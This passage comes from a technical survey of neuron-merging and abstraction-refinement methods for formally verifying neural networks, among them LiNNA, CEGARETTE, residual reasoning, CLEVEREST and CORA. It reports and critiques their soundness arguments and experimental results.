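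Comparing neurons by their values can reveal similarities that comparing their weights would miss. If two pixels always have the same brightness in the data, a neuron that reads only the first pixel can have the same values as one that reads only the second, although their incoming weights are quite different.

Two of LiNNA's three developers had already used this idea in *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), which groups neurons with similar values by k-means clustering. It keeps the neuron closest to the centre of each group and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. It then runs DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that computes neuron bounds, on the reduced network and widens the bounds so that the proofs also hold for the original. On an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7%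 of the neurons removed, DeepAbstract succeeded for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, it succeeded for 63 images. With 19.4% removed, it succeeded for none, although DeepPoly could still verify 196 on the reduced network.

According to Mohr, LiNNA can remove about 60% of the neurons before its accuracy on test images suffers, compared with 40% for DeepAbstract and 30% for Prabhakar's method. In four-layer networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, Chau and colleagues could remove 80% with LiNNA and 55% with Prabhakar's method. They also ran LiNNA on incoming weights instead of values, and this version was less accurate than both semantic methods. The data therefore seems to matter as well as the linear combinations.

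Test accuracy favours the semantic methods because the test images resemble the samples used to build the reduced network. Prabhakar's error bound covers even inputs that look nothing like the data, an advantage this comparison doesn't measure.

### What the reduced network guarantees

A merge in CEGAR-NN can only increase the output, whereas a replacement in LiNNA can increase or decrease it. In the example above, y = 2a − b + c became y = 3a + b. If a fourth image gives a = 2, b = 1 and c = 8, the original output is 11 and the reduced one is 7. For the query y > 10, a verifier could return UNSAT on the reduced network even though the original violates the property.

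The reduced network over-approximates the original only together with an error bound. If the two outputs never differ by more than E, the original output lies within E of the reduced one. Chau and colleagues give the bound

E = λ‖W‖ε · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−2)),  with r = λ(‖W‖ + η),

where

- L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers;
- λ limits the steepness of the activation function and equals 1 for ReLU;
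- ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix;
- ε is the largest error of any single replacement on the samples;
- η measures how much weight the replacements shift onto the basis neurons.

This bound is of little use for verification because the theorem covers only the sample inputs, and running the original network on those gives the exact output. A verification query usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a program would need an ε that holds for every input in the allowed range. LiNNA doesn't derive such an ε, though a program might be able to do so from neuron bounds.

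The bound also grows very quickly with depth. With five hidden layers, ‖W‖ = 10, ε = 0.01 and η = 0, it exceeds 11,000. Chau and colleagues call the bound "still not very practical", and Mohr describes the formal connection between the two networks as still too broad.

The proof also seems to contain an error. The definition of η adds up the coefficients before taking the absolute value, so coefficients of 5 and −5 cancel. But if earlier replacements make the two basis neurons wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, their combination is wrong by 1. Taking absolute values first would repair the theorem but would make the bound even larger.

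DeepAbstract's transferred proofs have a similar gap, because the margin they add for each merged neuron also comes from the samples. Let v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), with x = 1 as the only sample. Both neurons equal 1 there, so the program can merge them with a margin of zero. If x can rise to 1.1, v₁ + v₂ reaches 2.3, but the transferred upper bound is 2.2. More samples would make such failures less likely but wouldn't rule them out, so the 195 proofs hold only if the margins are also large enough for inputs that weren't sampled.

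In practice, LiNNA's errors are much smaller than the theory allows. Chau and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons from a three-layer MNIST network and compared each replacement's error on test images with its largest error on the training samples. The typical error was far below that maximum, although some neurons exceeded it on some images. This is good evidence that the reduced network behaves like the original on similar images, but it is not enough for verification.

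### Three rules for restoring a neuron

LiNNA doesn't answer verification queries, so a counterexample in these experiments is an image that the reduced and original networks label differently. The program restores removed neurons one at a time to correct the reduced network's label.

Restoring neuron i returns its original outgoing weights and subtracts the shares that the basis neurons had taken over. Its incoming weights are harder to restore because some neurons in the previous layer may still be missing. The program redistributes the weights from those missing neurons among the ones that remain, so a restored neuron in a later layer can still have the wrong value. A restored neuron in the first hidden layer is exact because its inputs come directly from the image.

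Let x be the counterexample, vᵢ the value of neuron i in the original network and sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ the value of its replacement. The *difference rule* restores the neuron with the largest

|vᵢ − sᵢ|.

One run of the original network on x provides all these scores. They measure only the error of each replacement, not its effect on the output.

The *look-ahead rule* measures that effect directly. For each removed neuron i, the program builds the network N̄ᵢ in which i is back in place, and calculates

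g(N(x), N̄ᵢ(x)),

where g is a loss function that measures how far apart two outputs are. It restores the neuron with the smallest result. If half of the neurons in a network with five layers of 100 are missing, the first restoration takes 250 trials.

The extra work can lead to a better choice. Suppose that two removed neurons, p and q, feed the output with weights 0.1 and 4, and that their replacements are too low by 3 and 1. The output is then too low by 4.3. The difference rule restores p, which leaves an error of 4, but look-ahead restores q, which leaves an error of 0.3. Look-ahead would also choose the best split in the three-neuron example on which CEGAR-NN's score fails.

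The *gradient rule* is a compromise between these two. The program calculates how g depends on the incoming weights of the basis neurons and takes one small training step to reduce it, which changes the replacement's value from sᵢ to s′ᵢ. The idea is to restore a neuron if this would move its value in the same direction as the training step. The paper gives the score as

(s′ᵢ − vᵢ)(sᵢ − vᵢ),

and the program restores the neuron with the highest one.

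This formula doesn't seem to match the idea. If sᵢ = 2 and vᵢ = 5, restoring the neuron raises its value by 3. A training step that raises the replacement to 3 scores 6, but a step that lowers it to 1 scores 12, even though restoring the neuron would move the value in the opposite direction. The product (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)(vᵢ − sᵢ) would give 3 and −3, as intended. The program may well use a correct version, so the results for this rule may not come from the printed formula.

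The median time to repair one image was 0.02 to 0.03 seconds with the difference rule, 0.05 to 0.08 seconds with the gradient rule and 1.1 to 2.4 seconds with look-ahead. Look-ahead's extra second or two would be worthwhile if it saved even one verification query that takes minutes.

### Repairing one image at a time

For the first test, Chau and colleagues removed half the neurons from four MNIST networks with three to six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For each network, they collected 1,000 counterexamples and counted how many neurons they had to restore under each rule to correct the label.

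Look-ahead needed the fewest restorations, with a median of one or two. The gradient rule needed more, and the difference rule needed the most on all four networks. In the five-layer network, one or two restorations are less than 1% of the 250 missing neurons. The order of restoration clearly matters on this measure, unlike in the CNN-ABS experiments, where five importance scores did little better than a random order. However, correcting the label of one image is much easier than proving a property for every image in a range.

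Look-ahead mostly restored neurons in the first hidden layer, and few or none in the later ones. The other two rules spread their choices more evenly, although they also favoured the first layer more as the networks got deeper. Chau and colleagues suggest that the first layers influence the output more. LiNNA's way of restoring neurons probably contributes too. Only a first-layer neuron is sure to regain its exact value, and correcting an error there stops it from spreading through the later layers.

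ARVerifier's depth factor also prioritizes early layers, and NARv's dependency graph often requires the program to undo changes there first. LiNNA's result somewhat supports that preference, though the pattern could differ in networks that merge or freeze neurons.

### Why fewer restorations can mean lower accuracy

The second test measured accuracy on the whole test set. For example, Chau and colleagues reduced a five-layer MNIST network by 90% and then restored neurons until the reduction was 80%. They compared the result with the same network reduced directly by 80%, and repeated this for other reduction rates. The two networks in each comparison were the same size, so they differed only in which neurons they contained.

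Here the difference rule did best, and it was more accurate than the direct reduction. The gradient and look-ahead rules performed similarly to each other. Reducing a network too far and then restoring neurons can therefore be better than stopping earlier. One reason is that the variance method chooses which neurons to remove without checking how well the others can replace them, whereas the difference rule measures the error of each replacement afterwards.

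Chau and colleagues add that refinement can optimise for the inputs at hand, while the original reduction uses the training set. If those inputs included test images, part of the improvement would come from tuning the network to the same images used to evaluate it.

Look-ahead can do worse because it optimises the output for a single image, on which the remaining errors may happen to cancel. Suppose that three removed neurons p, q and r, each with an outgoing weight of 1, contribute errors of +2, −3 and +3 to the output. Look-ahead restores p, which brings the total error from +2 to 0, and stops. On another image, the remaining errors from q and r might be −1 and +4, so the output would be wrong by 3. The difference rule restores q and r before p, so it needs three steps to bring the error to zero, but the resulting network is correct on both images.

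Look-ahead's preference for the first layer may also be a disadvantage after a severe reduction. If the program removes neurons evenly, a 90% reduction leaves about ten in each layer, and look-ahead may add most of the restored neurons to the first. Ashok and colleagues found that the later layers of their six-layer MNIST networks could shrink to about 30 neurons each with accuracy still at roughly 95%. Ten neurons in a later layer may be too few, however good the first layer is. This explanation is uncertain because Chau and colleagues measured where the rules restore neurons at a 50% reduction, and the pattern could change at 90%.

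The number of restored neurons is arguably the more relevant measure for a verification loop, which aims to eliminate a spurious counterexample while keeping the network small. But a repair that relies on errors cancelling out achieves very little if the next query returns another spurious counterexample at a slightly different input. A program could reduce this risk by applying look-ahead to several inputs at once and restoring the neuron that helps most on average.

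These findings date from 2023 and come from small, fully connected MNIST networks. Chau and colleagues didn't include a random restoration order as a control, nor did they test the rules inside a verifier. No one appears to have tested the three rules since. Mohr's dissertation describes them again without new measurements, and the research group's project page, Live Lab's *Abstraction of Neural Network*, lists no abstraction paper after the LiNNA paper.

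## CEGARETTE, residual reasoning and CLEVEREST: making repeated rounds cheaper

A loop that runs for k rounds takes the combined time of k backend queries,

T(N̄₁) + T(N̄₂) + … + T(N̄ₖ),

where N̄₁ is the coarsest network and T is the time the backend needs for each query. Verifying the original network directly takes T(N). The early terms of the sum are usually small, but later networks get closer to N in size, and the backend starts from scratch on each one. A few late rounds can therefore cost more than the single query they were meant to replace.

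Three extensions of CEGAR-NN, the system that merges neurons with the same effect on the output, try to reduce total verification time in ways other than choosing better neurons to restore. CEGARETTE aims for fewer rounds by making the property harder to violate on the abstract network. Residual reasoning shortens later queries by letting the backend skip parts of the search that an earlier query covered. CLEVEREST tries a quick adversarial attack first and skips the backend query if the attack finds a counterexample. CEGARETTE and CLEVEREST can help from the first round, but residual reasoning can help only from the second, and CNN-ABS found most of its answers in the first.

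### CEGARETTE: raising the threshold

Merging raises the network's output, often by a lot, even where the original output is far below the threshold. CEGARETTE compensates by changing the property as well as the network. If merging raises the output by at least d for every allowed input, CEGARETTE can replace the unwanted condition y > c with y > c + d.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons:

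v₁ = ReLU(10x),  v₂ = ReLU(x),  y = 3v₁ + 4v₂.

The query is whether y can exceed 800. On this range y = 34x, so the output lies between 680 and 714 and the answer is UNSAT. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 7. The abstract network computes 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every allowed input is a spurious counterexample. CEGAR-NN would have to split the neuron again and verify the original network. But the abstract output is always at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so the abstract output exceeds the original by at least 686. CEGARETTE therefore checks whether the abstract output can exceed 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its maximum is 1,470, so CEGARETTE returns UNSAT after one round.

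The tightened query is sound. If the original network N violates the property at x, then N(x) > c, so N̄(x) ≥ N(x) + d > c + d, and x also satisfies the tightened query. If the tightened query is UNSAT, the property therefore holds for N.

To find d, the program computes a lower bound L on the abstract output and an upper bound U on the original output, and sets d = max(0, L − U). After a spurious counterexample, it splits a neuron with CEGAR-NN's procedure and recomputes d for the new network. Once refinement has fully restored N, L can't exceed U, so d is 0, the query is the original one, and the loop still terminates.

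This way of computing d has a serious weakness that Cohen and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose that d is positive and the tightened query is UNSAT. Then every allowed x satisfies

L ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c + d = c + L − U,

which implies U ≤ c. But U is an upper bound on the original output, so U ≤ c proves the property by itself, with no abstract network and no backend. In the example, U is 714 and the threshold is 800. If U is above c and d is positive, the raised threshold is still below L, and every allowed input remains a counterexample. Raising the threshold can therefore only help on queries that the bounds have already settled, and it doesn't always help there. For the query y > 720, the raised threshold is 1,406, which the abstract network exceeds.

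Directly bounding the difference between the two networks on the same input would give a more accurate estimate of the gap and could avoid this. In the example, N̄(x) − N(x) = 36x, which is at least 720. The program gets 686 because it compares the lowest abstract output with the highest original output, which occur at different inputs. Cohen and colleagues list other ways of tightening the property as future work.

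### What CEGARETTE gained in 2023

The evaluation compares CEGARETTE with CEGAR-NN on robustness queries, using Marabou as the backend for both. It covers the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours per query, and three MNIST networks, with a limit of three days. For MNIST, Cohen and colleagues tried 10,000 random points near each image and discarded the query if the network misclassified any of them, which removed the easiest violations. The last two columns of the table cover only queries that both tools solved. In each column, the first number counts the queries on which CEGAR-NN did better, and the second counts those on which CEGARETTE did better.

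| Networks | Hidden neurons | Queries | Solved by CEGAR-NN | Solved by CEGARETTE | Fewer refinement steps | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 900 | 397 | 851 | 73 / 2 | 272 / 115 |
| MNIST-1 | 144 | 664 | 396 | 576 | 1 / 283 | 127 / 252 |
| MNIST-2 | 320 | 946 | 230 | 718 | 0 / 133 | 83 / 134 |
| MNIST-3 | 224 | 696 | 595 | 529 | 6 / 51 | 195 / 263 |

(The MNIST query counts are the sums of solved and timed-out queries. The paper's text gives 653, 797 and 560.)

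CEGARETTE solved 2,674 queries and CEGAR-NN solved 1,618, a gain of 65%. On MNIST, CEGARETTE often needed fewer refinement steps, as intended. The evaluation doesn't give the sizes of the abstract networks, but each step splits a merged neuron, so fewer steps also mean a smaller final network. Fewer steps don't explain the gain on ACAS Xu. CEGARETTE solved more than twice as many of those queries as CEGAR-NN, but on those both solved, CEGAR-NN more often needed fewer steps and was more often faster. On MNIST-3, CEGARETTE timed out on 66 more queries than CEGAR-NN.

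Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the changed property, because both tools merge and split neurons in the same way and use the same backend. However, CEGARETTE also computes bounds on the original network, and these seem to matter a great deal. With interval arithmetic, CEGARETTE finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. It finished 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with symbolic bound tightening, which tracks how a neuron's bounds depend on the input. A version of CEGAR-NN that first checks whether U ≤ c would be an obvious control. If the program follows the printed algorithm, that check should prove whatever the raised threshold can.

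### Residual reasoning: skipping branches after a split

Marabou searches by case splitting, so each query produces a tree in which every branch fixes the phases of some neurons. If Marabou finds that a branch contains no violation, it normally discards this fact when the query ends. With residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues store such facts and reuse them when verifying the next, refined network.

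Take two inc neurons and the neuron t that replaces them after a merge:

a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),  b = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),  t = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are never negative. Suppose that the backend has ruled out any violation on the abstract network with t active, that is, with x₁ > x₂. It then finds a spurious counterexample with t inactive, and the program splits t back into a and b. According to the rule that Elboher and colleagues prove, the next search can skip every case in which a and b are both active.

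To see why, suppose some input x violates the property on the refined network with both neurons active. Refinement never raises the output here, so x also violates the property on the abstract network. The layers before the split haven't changed, and t has the larger of each pair of incoming weights, so t is active at x too. But the backend has already ruled out violations with t active, so no such x exists.

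The same argument proves more than Elboher and colleagues claim, because it requires only one of the two neurons to be active. In the example, a is active only if x₁ > 2x₂, and b only if 2x₁ > 3x₂, and either condition implies x₁ > x₂. The backend could therefore skip three of the four phase combinations instead of one, leaving only the case in which both neurons are inactive. For dec neurons the phases are reversed. If the backend has ruled out violations with the merged neuron inactive, the published rule excludes the case in which both restored neurons are inactive.

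The program stores each fact as a logical clause, here "a is inactive or b is inactive". If the backend later assumes that a is active, it can set b to inactive without a case split. After further refinement, the program replaces the name of each split neuron in the clause with the names of its parts.

In a real search, the backend usually rules out a phase of t only after fixing the phases of other neurons, which limits where it can reuse the fact. In the earlier layers and in t's own layer, the new search must have fixed the same phases. In later layers, every inc neuron must be active and every dec neuron inactive, because refinement can lower an inc neuron's value. An inc neuron that is active after refinement was therefore active before it, but an inactive one may have been active before, and the old fact would not cover that case. In a saturated ACAS Xu network, the layers after the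 first hidden layer contain up to 20 neurons, so these conditions are probably hard to meet for merges near the input.

The proof also requires each refinement step to undo the most recent merge, so that the output can't rise. NARv uses its dependency graph for the same purpose, which still leaves some choice among the permitted steps. Here the merging order fully determines the restoration order, so the counterexample has no influence on it.

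As a result, a split may not eliminate the spurious counterexample. In the example from Elboher and colleagues, the query is y > 14, and the input (0, 1) gives 16 on the abstract network but 9 on the original. The program splits a merged inc neuron that is inactive at this input, so both of its parts are inactive too, and the output stays at 16. The stored fact shortens the next search, but the backend can still return the same counterexample.

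### The 2022 results and a disputed baseline

Elboher and colleagues built the method into Marabou and called the result AR⁴. They compared it with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries (900 on robustness and 180 on safety properties), with a two-hour limit per query.

| | AR⁴ | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness queries solved, out of 900 | 805 | 784 |
| Safety queries solved, out of 180 | 173 | 171 |
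| Queries that only this tool solved | 28 | 5 |
| Queries on which this tool was faster | 188 | 119 |
| Average number of search-tree states visited | 5.6 | 7.2 |

AR⁴ had 18.4% fewer timeouts. Elboher and colleagues counted run times within five seconds of each other as a tie, and most queries were ties. The search trees were small, so a 21.5% reduction meant skipping only about one and a half states per query. Storing and checking the facts took more than 9% of the average run time (82 of 885 seconds). The method also requires changes inside the verifier, so a user can't simply switch to a faster backend.

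These results make CEGARETTE's gain on ACAS Xu look doubtful. CEGAR-NN timed out on 116 of the 900 robustness queries here, but on 501 in the CEGARETTE experiments. The same research group ran both sets of experiments, with the same time limit, the same processor model and apparently the same queries. CEGARETTE solved 851 queries, which is 454 more than CEGAR-NN solved in the CEGARETTE experiments but only 67 more than the 784 that CEGAR-NN solved in 2022. Neither paper explains why CEGAR-NN's results differ, though changes in the software may be the reason.

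### CLEVEREST: attacking the abstract network first

An abstract network that is too coarse usually has many spurious counterexamples, and finding one doesn't require a complete verifier. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) searches for them with projected gradient descent, the attack that ARVerifier later used to generate its samples. Each round starts with an attack on the abstract network. If the attack finds a violating input, CLEVEREST treats it like a counterexample from the backend, and after any refinement it attacks again. It calls the backend only when the attack fails.

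A failed attack doesn't show that the abstract network is safe. In the experiments, the attack used 10 random starts of 10 steps each, so it tried at most 100 of infinitely many inputs. Only the backend can return UNSAT, so the attack can save time without making the loop unsound, but every UNSAT query still needs at least one backend call.

Attacks on image classifiers usually allow the same maximum change to every pixel, whereas ACAS Xu properties set a different range for each input. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the attack the centre and half-width of each range. If the inputs lie in [0, 1] and [0.5, 1], the centre is (0.5, 0.75) and the half-widths are 0.5 and 0.25. They also replace the usual measure of classification error. If the desired behaviour is yᵢ > cᵢ for several outputs, the attack tries to lower the product of the margins max(yᵢ − cᵢ, 0), which becomes zero as soon as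 one condition fails.

CLEVEREST can also use the attack while it builds the first abstract network. After each merge, it tests the new network on the inputs it has collected and then runs the attack. If it finds a violation, it undoes the last merge and stops. CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided abstraction has the same stopping rule but uses a fixed set of random inputs.

### What the attack saved

Zhao and colleagues tested the two uses of the attack separately and together. They ran two property queries on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a three-hour limit. All 90 queries are UNSAT.

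| | Solved, starting from saturation | Solved, attack-guided start | Backend calls per query, saturation | Backend calls per query, attack-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR-NN's loop | 41 | 55 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| CLEVEREST's loop | 61 | 62 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Using the attack in both places reduced the number of backend calls to the minimum. An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with about 1,007 seconds for a backend query in CEGAR-NN. On the queries that both methods solved, CEGAR-NN from saturation took 3,584 seconds on average and the full version of CLEVEREST took 2,076 seconds.

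CEGAR-NN made few backend calls, even though a query can need hundreds of splits. The program that Zhao and colleagues tested keeps splitting neurons until the counterexample disappears, and only then calls the backend again. The time spent on repeated rounds for these queries therefore came from one or two long searches, not from hundreds of short ones.

The increase from 41 to 61 solved queries overstates the time saved. On 28 of the 90 queries, CEGAR-NN's backend returned UNSAT for an abstract network that did have a violation. The original property holds in all 28 cases, so the final answer would have been correct, but only by luck, and Zhao and colleagues didn't count these queries as solved. Some of the developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN confirmed the fault and traced it to networks with both very small and very large weights. Saturation probably makes such networks more common, because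 each merge sums outgoing weights. The 2020 experiments also started from saturation and used the same 90 queries, so some of their 58 reported proofs may have the same problem.

CLEVEREST avoided these errors because the attack found violations that the backend could have missed. On the 41 queries that both loops solved when starting from saturation, CLEVEREST's loop was only 1.09 times as fast on average. The attack-guided start gives a fairer comparison because neither loop produced wrong answers with it. With that start, CLEVEREST's loop solved 62 queries, compared with 55 for the other loop, and was 1.64 times as fast on average.

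Both loops used the attack-guided start on the 900 robustness queries. CLEVEREST solved 877 and CEGAR-NN solved 860. CLEVEREST was faster on every query that both solved, by a factor of 29.5 on average. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of these queries have a real violation, although CEGAR-NN's developers had expected most answers to be UNSAT. The attack usually found a violation without a backend call. Attacking the original network once, before any merging, might have worked as well, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. If CEGARETTE's ACAS Xu queries are the same ones, raising the threshold can't explain its gain there either, because U is always above c when a real violation exists.

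A final experiment measured how large δ can be before a network stops being robust. The program narrows down the answer by binary search, and each step requires a full verification query. On 20 problems for a single network, with six hours per problem, CLEVEREST completed an average of 3.35 steps and CEGAR-NN 1.2. CLEVEREST completed more steps on 13 problems and the same number on the other seven.

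### Using them together

Cohen and colleagues write that CEGARETTE should be compatible with residual reasoning and CLEVEREST, but they didn't test any combination, and no later experiment appears to have done so. The savings would partly overlap. Residual reasoning reuses information from the backend's searches in earlier rounds, and a round that CLEVEREST ends with an attack produces no such information. With the attack-guided start, CLEVEREST called the backend only once per property query, so residual reasoning would have had no second search to shorten.

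No independent group seems to have rerun the three systems. The 2025 comparison by ARVerifier's developers included CEGAR-NN and NARv but none of these extensions. Elboher, Cohen and Katz returned to their own method in a journal article, *On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification*.

Two later projects also reduce repeated work. In their 2025 proposal for producing machine-checkable proofs, Elboher and colleagues run an ordinary verifier in every round and generate a proof only after it returns UNSAT. The backend then solves the last query twice, but it doesn't have to record proofs in the failed rounds. They haven't yet evaluated this loop. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusing facts about impossible branches across related queries on the same network. Since the network doesn't change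 between queries, the verifier doesn't have to translate facts about a merged neuron into facts about its parts.

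## CORA: merging by similar bounds and refining by a rate

The systems described so far refine a network by restoring particular neurons, and most rank the candidates first. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) instead use a single setting for the whole network, the share of neurons to keep. If a proof fails, the program raises this share and builds a new abstract network, without identifying which neurons caused the failure. The method is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, which means computing a set that contains every output a system can produce from a given set of inputs.

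### Replacing a group of neurons with an interval

CORA removes neurons whose values barely change over the allowed inputs. Let neuron i have the bounds [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The program sorts neurons into *merge buckets*. A bucket with centre c and tolerance δ holds neurons whose whole range lies between c − δ and c + δ. The program deletes all the neurons in a bucket B and adds an interval to the bias of each neuron q in the next layer:

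E_q = Σᵢ w(i, q)·[lᵢ, uᵢ], summed over the neurons i in B.

This interval covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed to q. For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(1 + 0.1x),  h₂ = ReLU(1.1 − 0.1x),  h₃ = ReLU(2x),

y = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

Both h₁ and h₂ stay between 1 and 1.1, so they fit into one bucket with a tolerance of 0.05. The range of h₃ is [0, 2], which is too wide. Deleting h₁ and h₂ adds 2·[1, 1.1] + [1, 1.1] = [3, 3.3] to the output's bias, and the reduced network is

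y ∈ ReLU(2x) + [3, 3.3].

The original output is 3.1 + 2.1x, which lies between 3.1 and 5.2. The reduced network allows values from 3 to 5.3, which is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 5.5 but not that it never exceeds 5.25. The range is wider because the interval does not capture that h₂ falls when h₁ rises.

CORA keeps both ends of a neuron's range, whereas NARv's freezing operation uses only one. CORA therefore doesn't need the labels or initial rewriting that CEGAR-NN's weight-based merging requires. The formula also works for several outputs at once and for other activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid and tanh.

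### Why the reduced network contains the original

Take any allowed input x. Each deleted neuron i has a value vᵢ(x) between lᵢ and uᵢ, so

Σᵢ w(i, q)·vᵢ(x) ∈ E_q.

The remaining neurons contribute the same amount to q as before. Because the reduced network adds the whole interval E_q, the set of values it computes for q contains the original value. Each later layer applies the same function as before to a set that contains its original input, so the resulting set contains its original output. The reduced network's output set for x therefore contains N(x). If the output set contains no unwanted output for any x, N doesn't produce one either.

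The argument extends to several layers because the program works from input to output, computing each layer's bounds from the set that the reduced earlier layers produce. That set contains all the original network's values, so the bounds are valid for both networks without the separate proof that NARv needs.

CORA represents these sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. In the example, it can describe h₁ and h₂ as 1.05 + 0.05β and 1.05 − 0.05β, with β between −1 and 1, so one rises as the other falls. Computing a zonotope takes a lot of computation in wide layers, so CORA first propagates plain intervals one layer ahead, uses them to choose which neurons to delete, and computes the zonotope only for the smaller layer.

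### Similar values or narrow ranges

The bucket's centre doesn't appear in the formula for E_q, so two neurons with the ranges [1, 1.1] and [5, 5.1] would add as much uncertainty as two neurons that both have the range [1, 1.1]. The buckets work because only neurons with narrow ranges fit into them. The neurons' similarity to each other doesn't make the result tighter.

Ladner and Althoff choose the buckets in two ways. *Static* buckets sit at the values where an activation function levels off, which are 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU. *Dynamic* buckets sit at the midpoints of the neurons' own ranges, and the program uses a bucket only if it contains at least two neurons. They recommend dynamic buckets for convolutional networks, because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours that are far from 0 and 1. By the formula, though, a program could delete every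 neuron whose range is narrower than 2δ. This would remove at least as many neurons for the same tolerance, including any narrow neuron that has no similar partner.

The selection also ignores outgoing weights, as CNN-ABS's importance scores do. The program may therefore delete a neuron with narrow bounds whose large outgoing weight makes it more harmful to remove than a neuron with wider bounds.

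### One input range at a time

The bounds hold only for the inputs in the query. If x could rise to 3 in the example, the original network would output 9.4 there but the reduced network would output at most 9.3, so it would no longer be an over-approximation. A new input range therefore usually needs a new reduced network.

A reduced network can be reused for any smaller input range inside the one it was built for, because the bounds still hold there. This helps verifiers that split the input range into parts and check each part separately. For one ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network once, to 61% of its neurons, and used it for every part. The average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the reduction. They also tested a network that controls a quadrotor. They built the reduced controller for a range 1.5 times as large as the current one, which let them reuse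 it in 60% of the remaining evaluations. The program used the original controller for the others.

The reduced network is also no longer an ordinary network, since some of its biases are intervals and it returns a set of outputs for each input. CORA handles sets anyway, but a backend such as Marabou expects a single number for each bias. Elboher and colleagues describe two ways around this in their 2025 proposal for checkable proofs. The program can replace the equation for a neuron's input z with two inequalities,

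Σⱼ w(j, q)·vⱼ + b⁻ ≤ z ≤ Σⱼ w(j, q)·vⱼ + b⁺,

where [b⁻, b⁺] is the interval bias. Alternatively, it can treat the bias as an extra input, as CNN-ABS does with disconnected neurons.

### Raising the rate

Ladner and Althoff use the term *reduction rate* (ρ) for the share of neurons kept, so a higher rate means less reduction. For a given rate, the program uses binary search to look for a suitable tolerance δ. It starts with a low rate and raises it whenever the reduced network is too coarse to prove the property. At ρ = 1 it uses the original network.

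A higher rate doesn't always give a tighter network, because a different tolerance can select different neurons. Suppose that four neurons feed the same neuron in the next layer:

| Neuron | Range | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | [0.9, 1.1] | 1 |
| B | [1.4, 1.6] | 1 |
| C | [1.9, 2.1] | 1 |
| D | [2.2, 2.4] | 10 |

Suppose also that the program fills dynamic buckets in order, starting with A's. With δ = 1.15, B and C go into A's bucket, and D stays because it has no partner. The rate is 25%, and the added interval has a width of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. With δ = 0.45, A and B have no partners and stay, but C and D share a bucket. The rate rises to 50%, but the width of the added interval also rises, to 0.2 + 10·0.2 = 2.2.

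Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, acknowledge this problem in a proof and give a remedy. When the program raises the rate, it may delete only neurons it also deleted at the lower rate. In the example, the program would then have to keep D, and deleting any two of the others would add an interval only 0.4 wide. With this restriction, the refined network's output set always lies inside the coarser one's. The method is sound either way, since the containment argument holds for any choice of neurons, but without the restriction the program might fail to prove a property at a higher rate that it could prove at a lower one.

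### How much of the reduction comes from merging

Ladner and Althoff measured the effect of the tolerance on MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons. The table shows how many neurons remained and, of the images the program could verify with the original network, what share it could still verify.

| Largest pixel change | δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images verified |
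|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes many more neurons, and the program still completes almost as many proofs at δ = 0.01. For the ReLU network, the tolerance makes little difference. Most of the neurons removed from it are inactive for every allowed input, so they always output zero and deleting them loses nothing. Any verifier that computes neuron bounds can leave them out without using abstraction.

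The ReLU results for the smaller pixel change also show that coarser merging can leave more neurons in the network instead of fewer. Raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.1 slightly increased the number of neurons. Ladner and Althoff explain that errors from early layers widen the ranges in later layers, so fewer neurons there fit into a bucket.

The method reduced three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 images to about 10% of their neurons on average. For a sigmoid network on MNIST, it also compressed the image before the first layer, keeping an average of 28 of the 784 inputs, and the time per image fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. These figures come from the 2023 preprint of *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

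### Finding the pixels that fix a prediction

Bassan and colleagues use the method to explain a classifier's predictions. An explanation is a set S of input features such that, if they keep their values, the predicted class stays the same however the other features vary within a distance ε. Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever 3x₁ + x₂ > 2, the input is (1, 1), and any feature that isn't fixed can fall to 0. Fixing x₁ keeps the sum at 3 or more, so {x₁} is an explanation, whereas fixing only x₂ lets the sum fall to 1. The set {x₁} is also *minimal*, because the class can change if x₁ is freed too.

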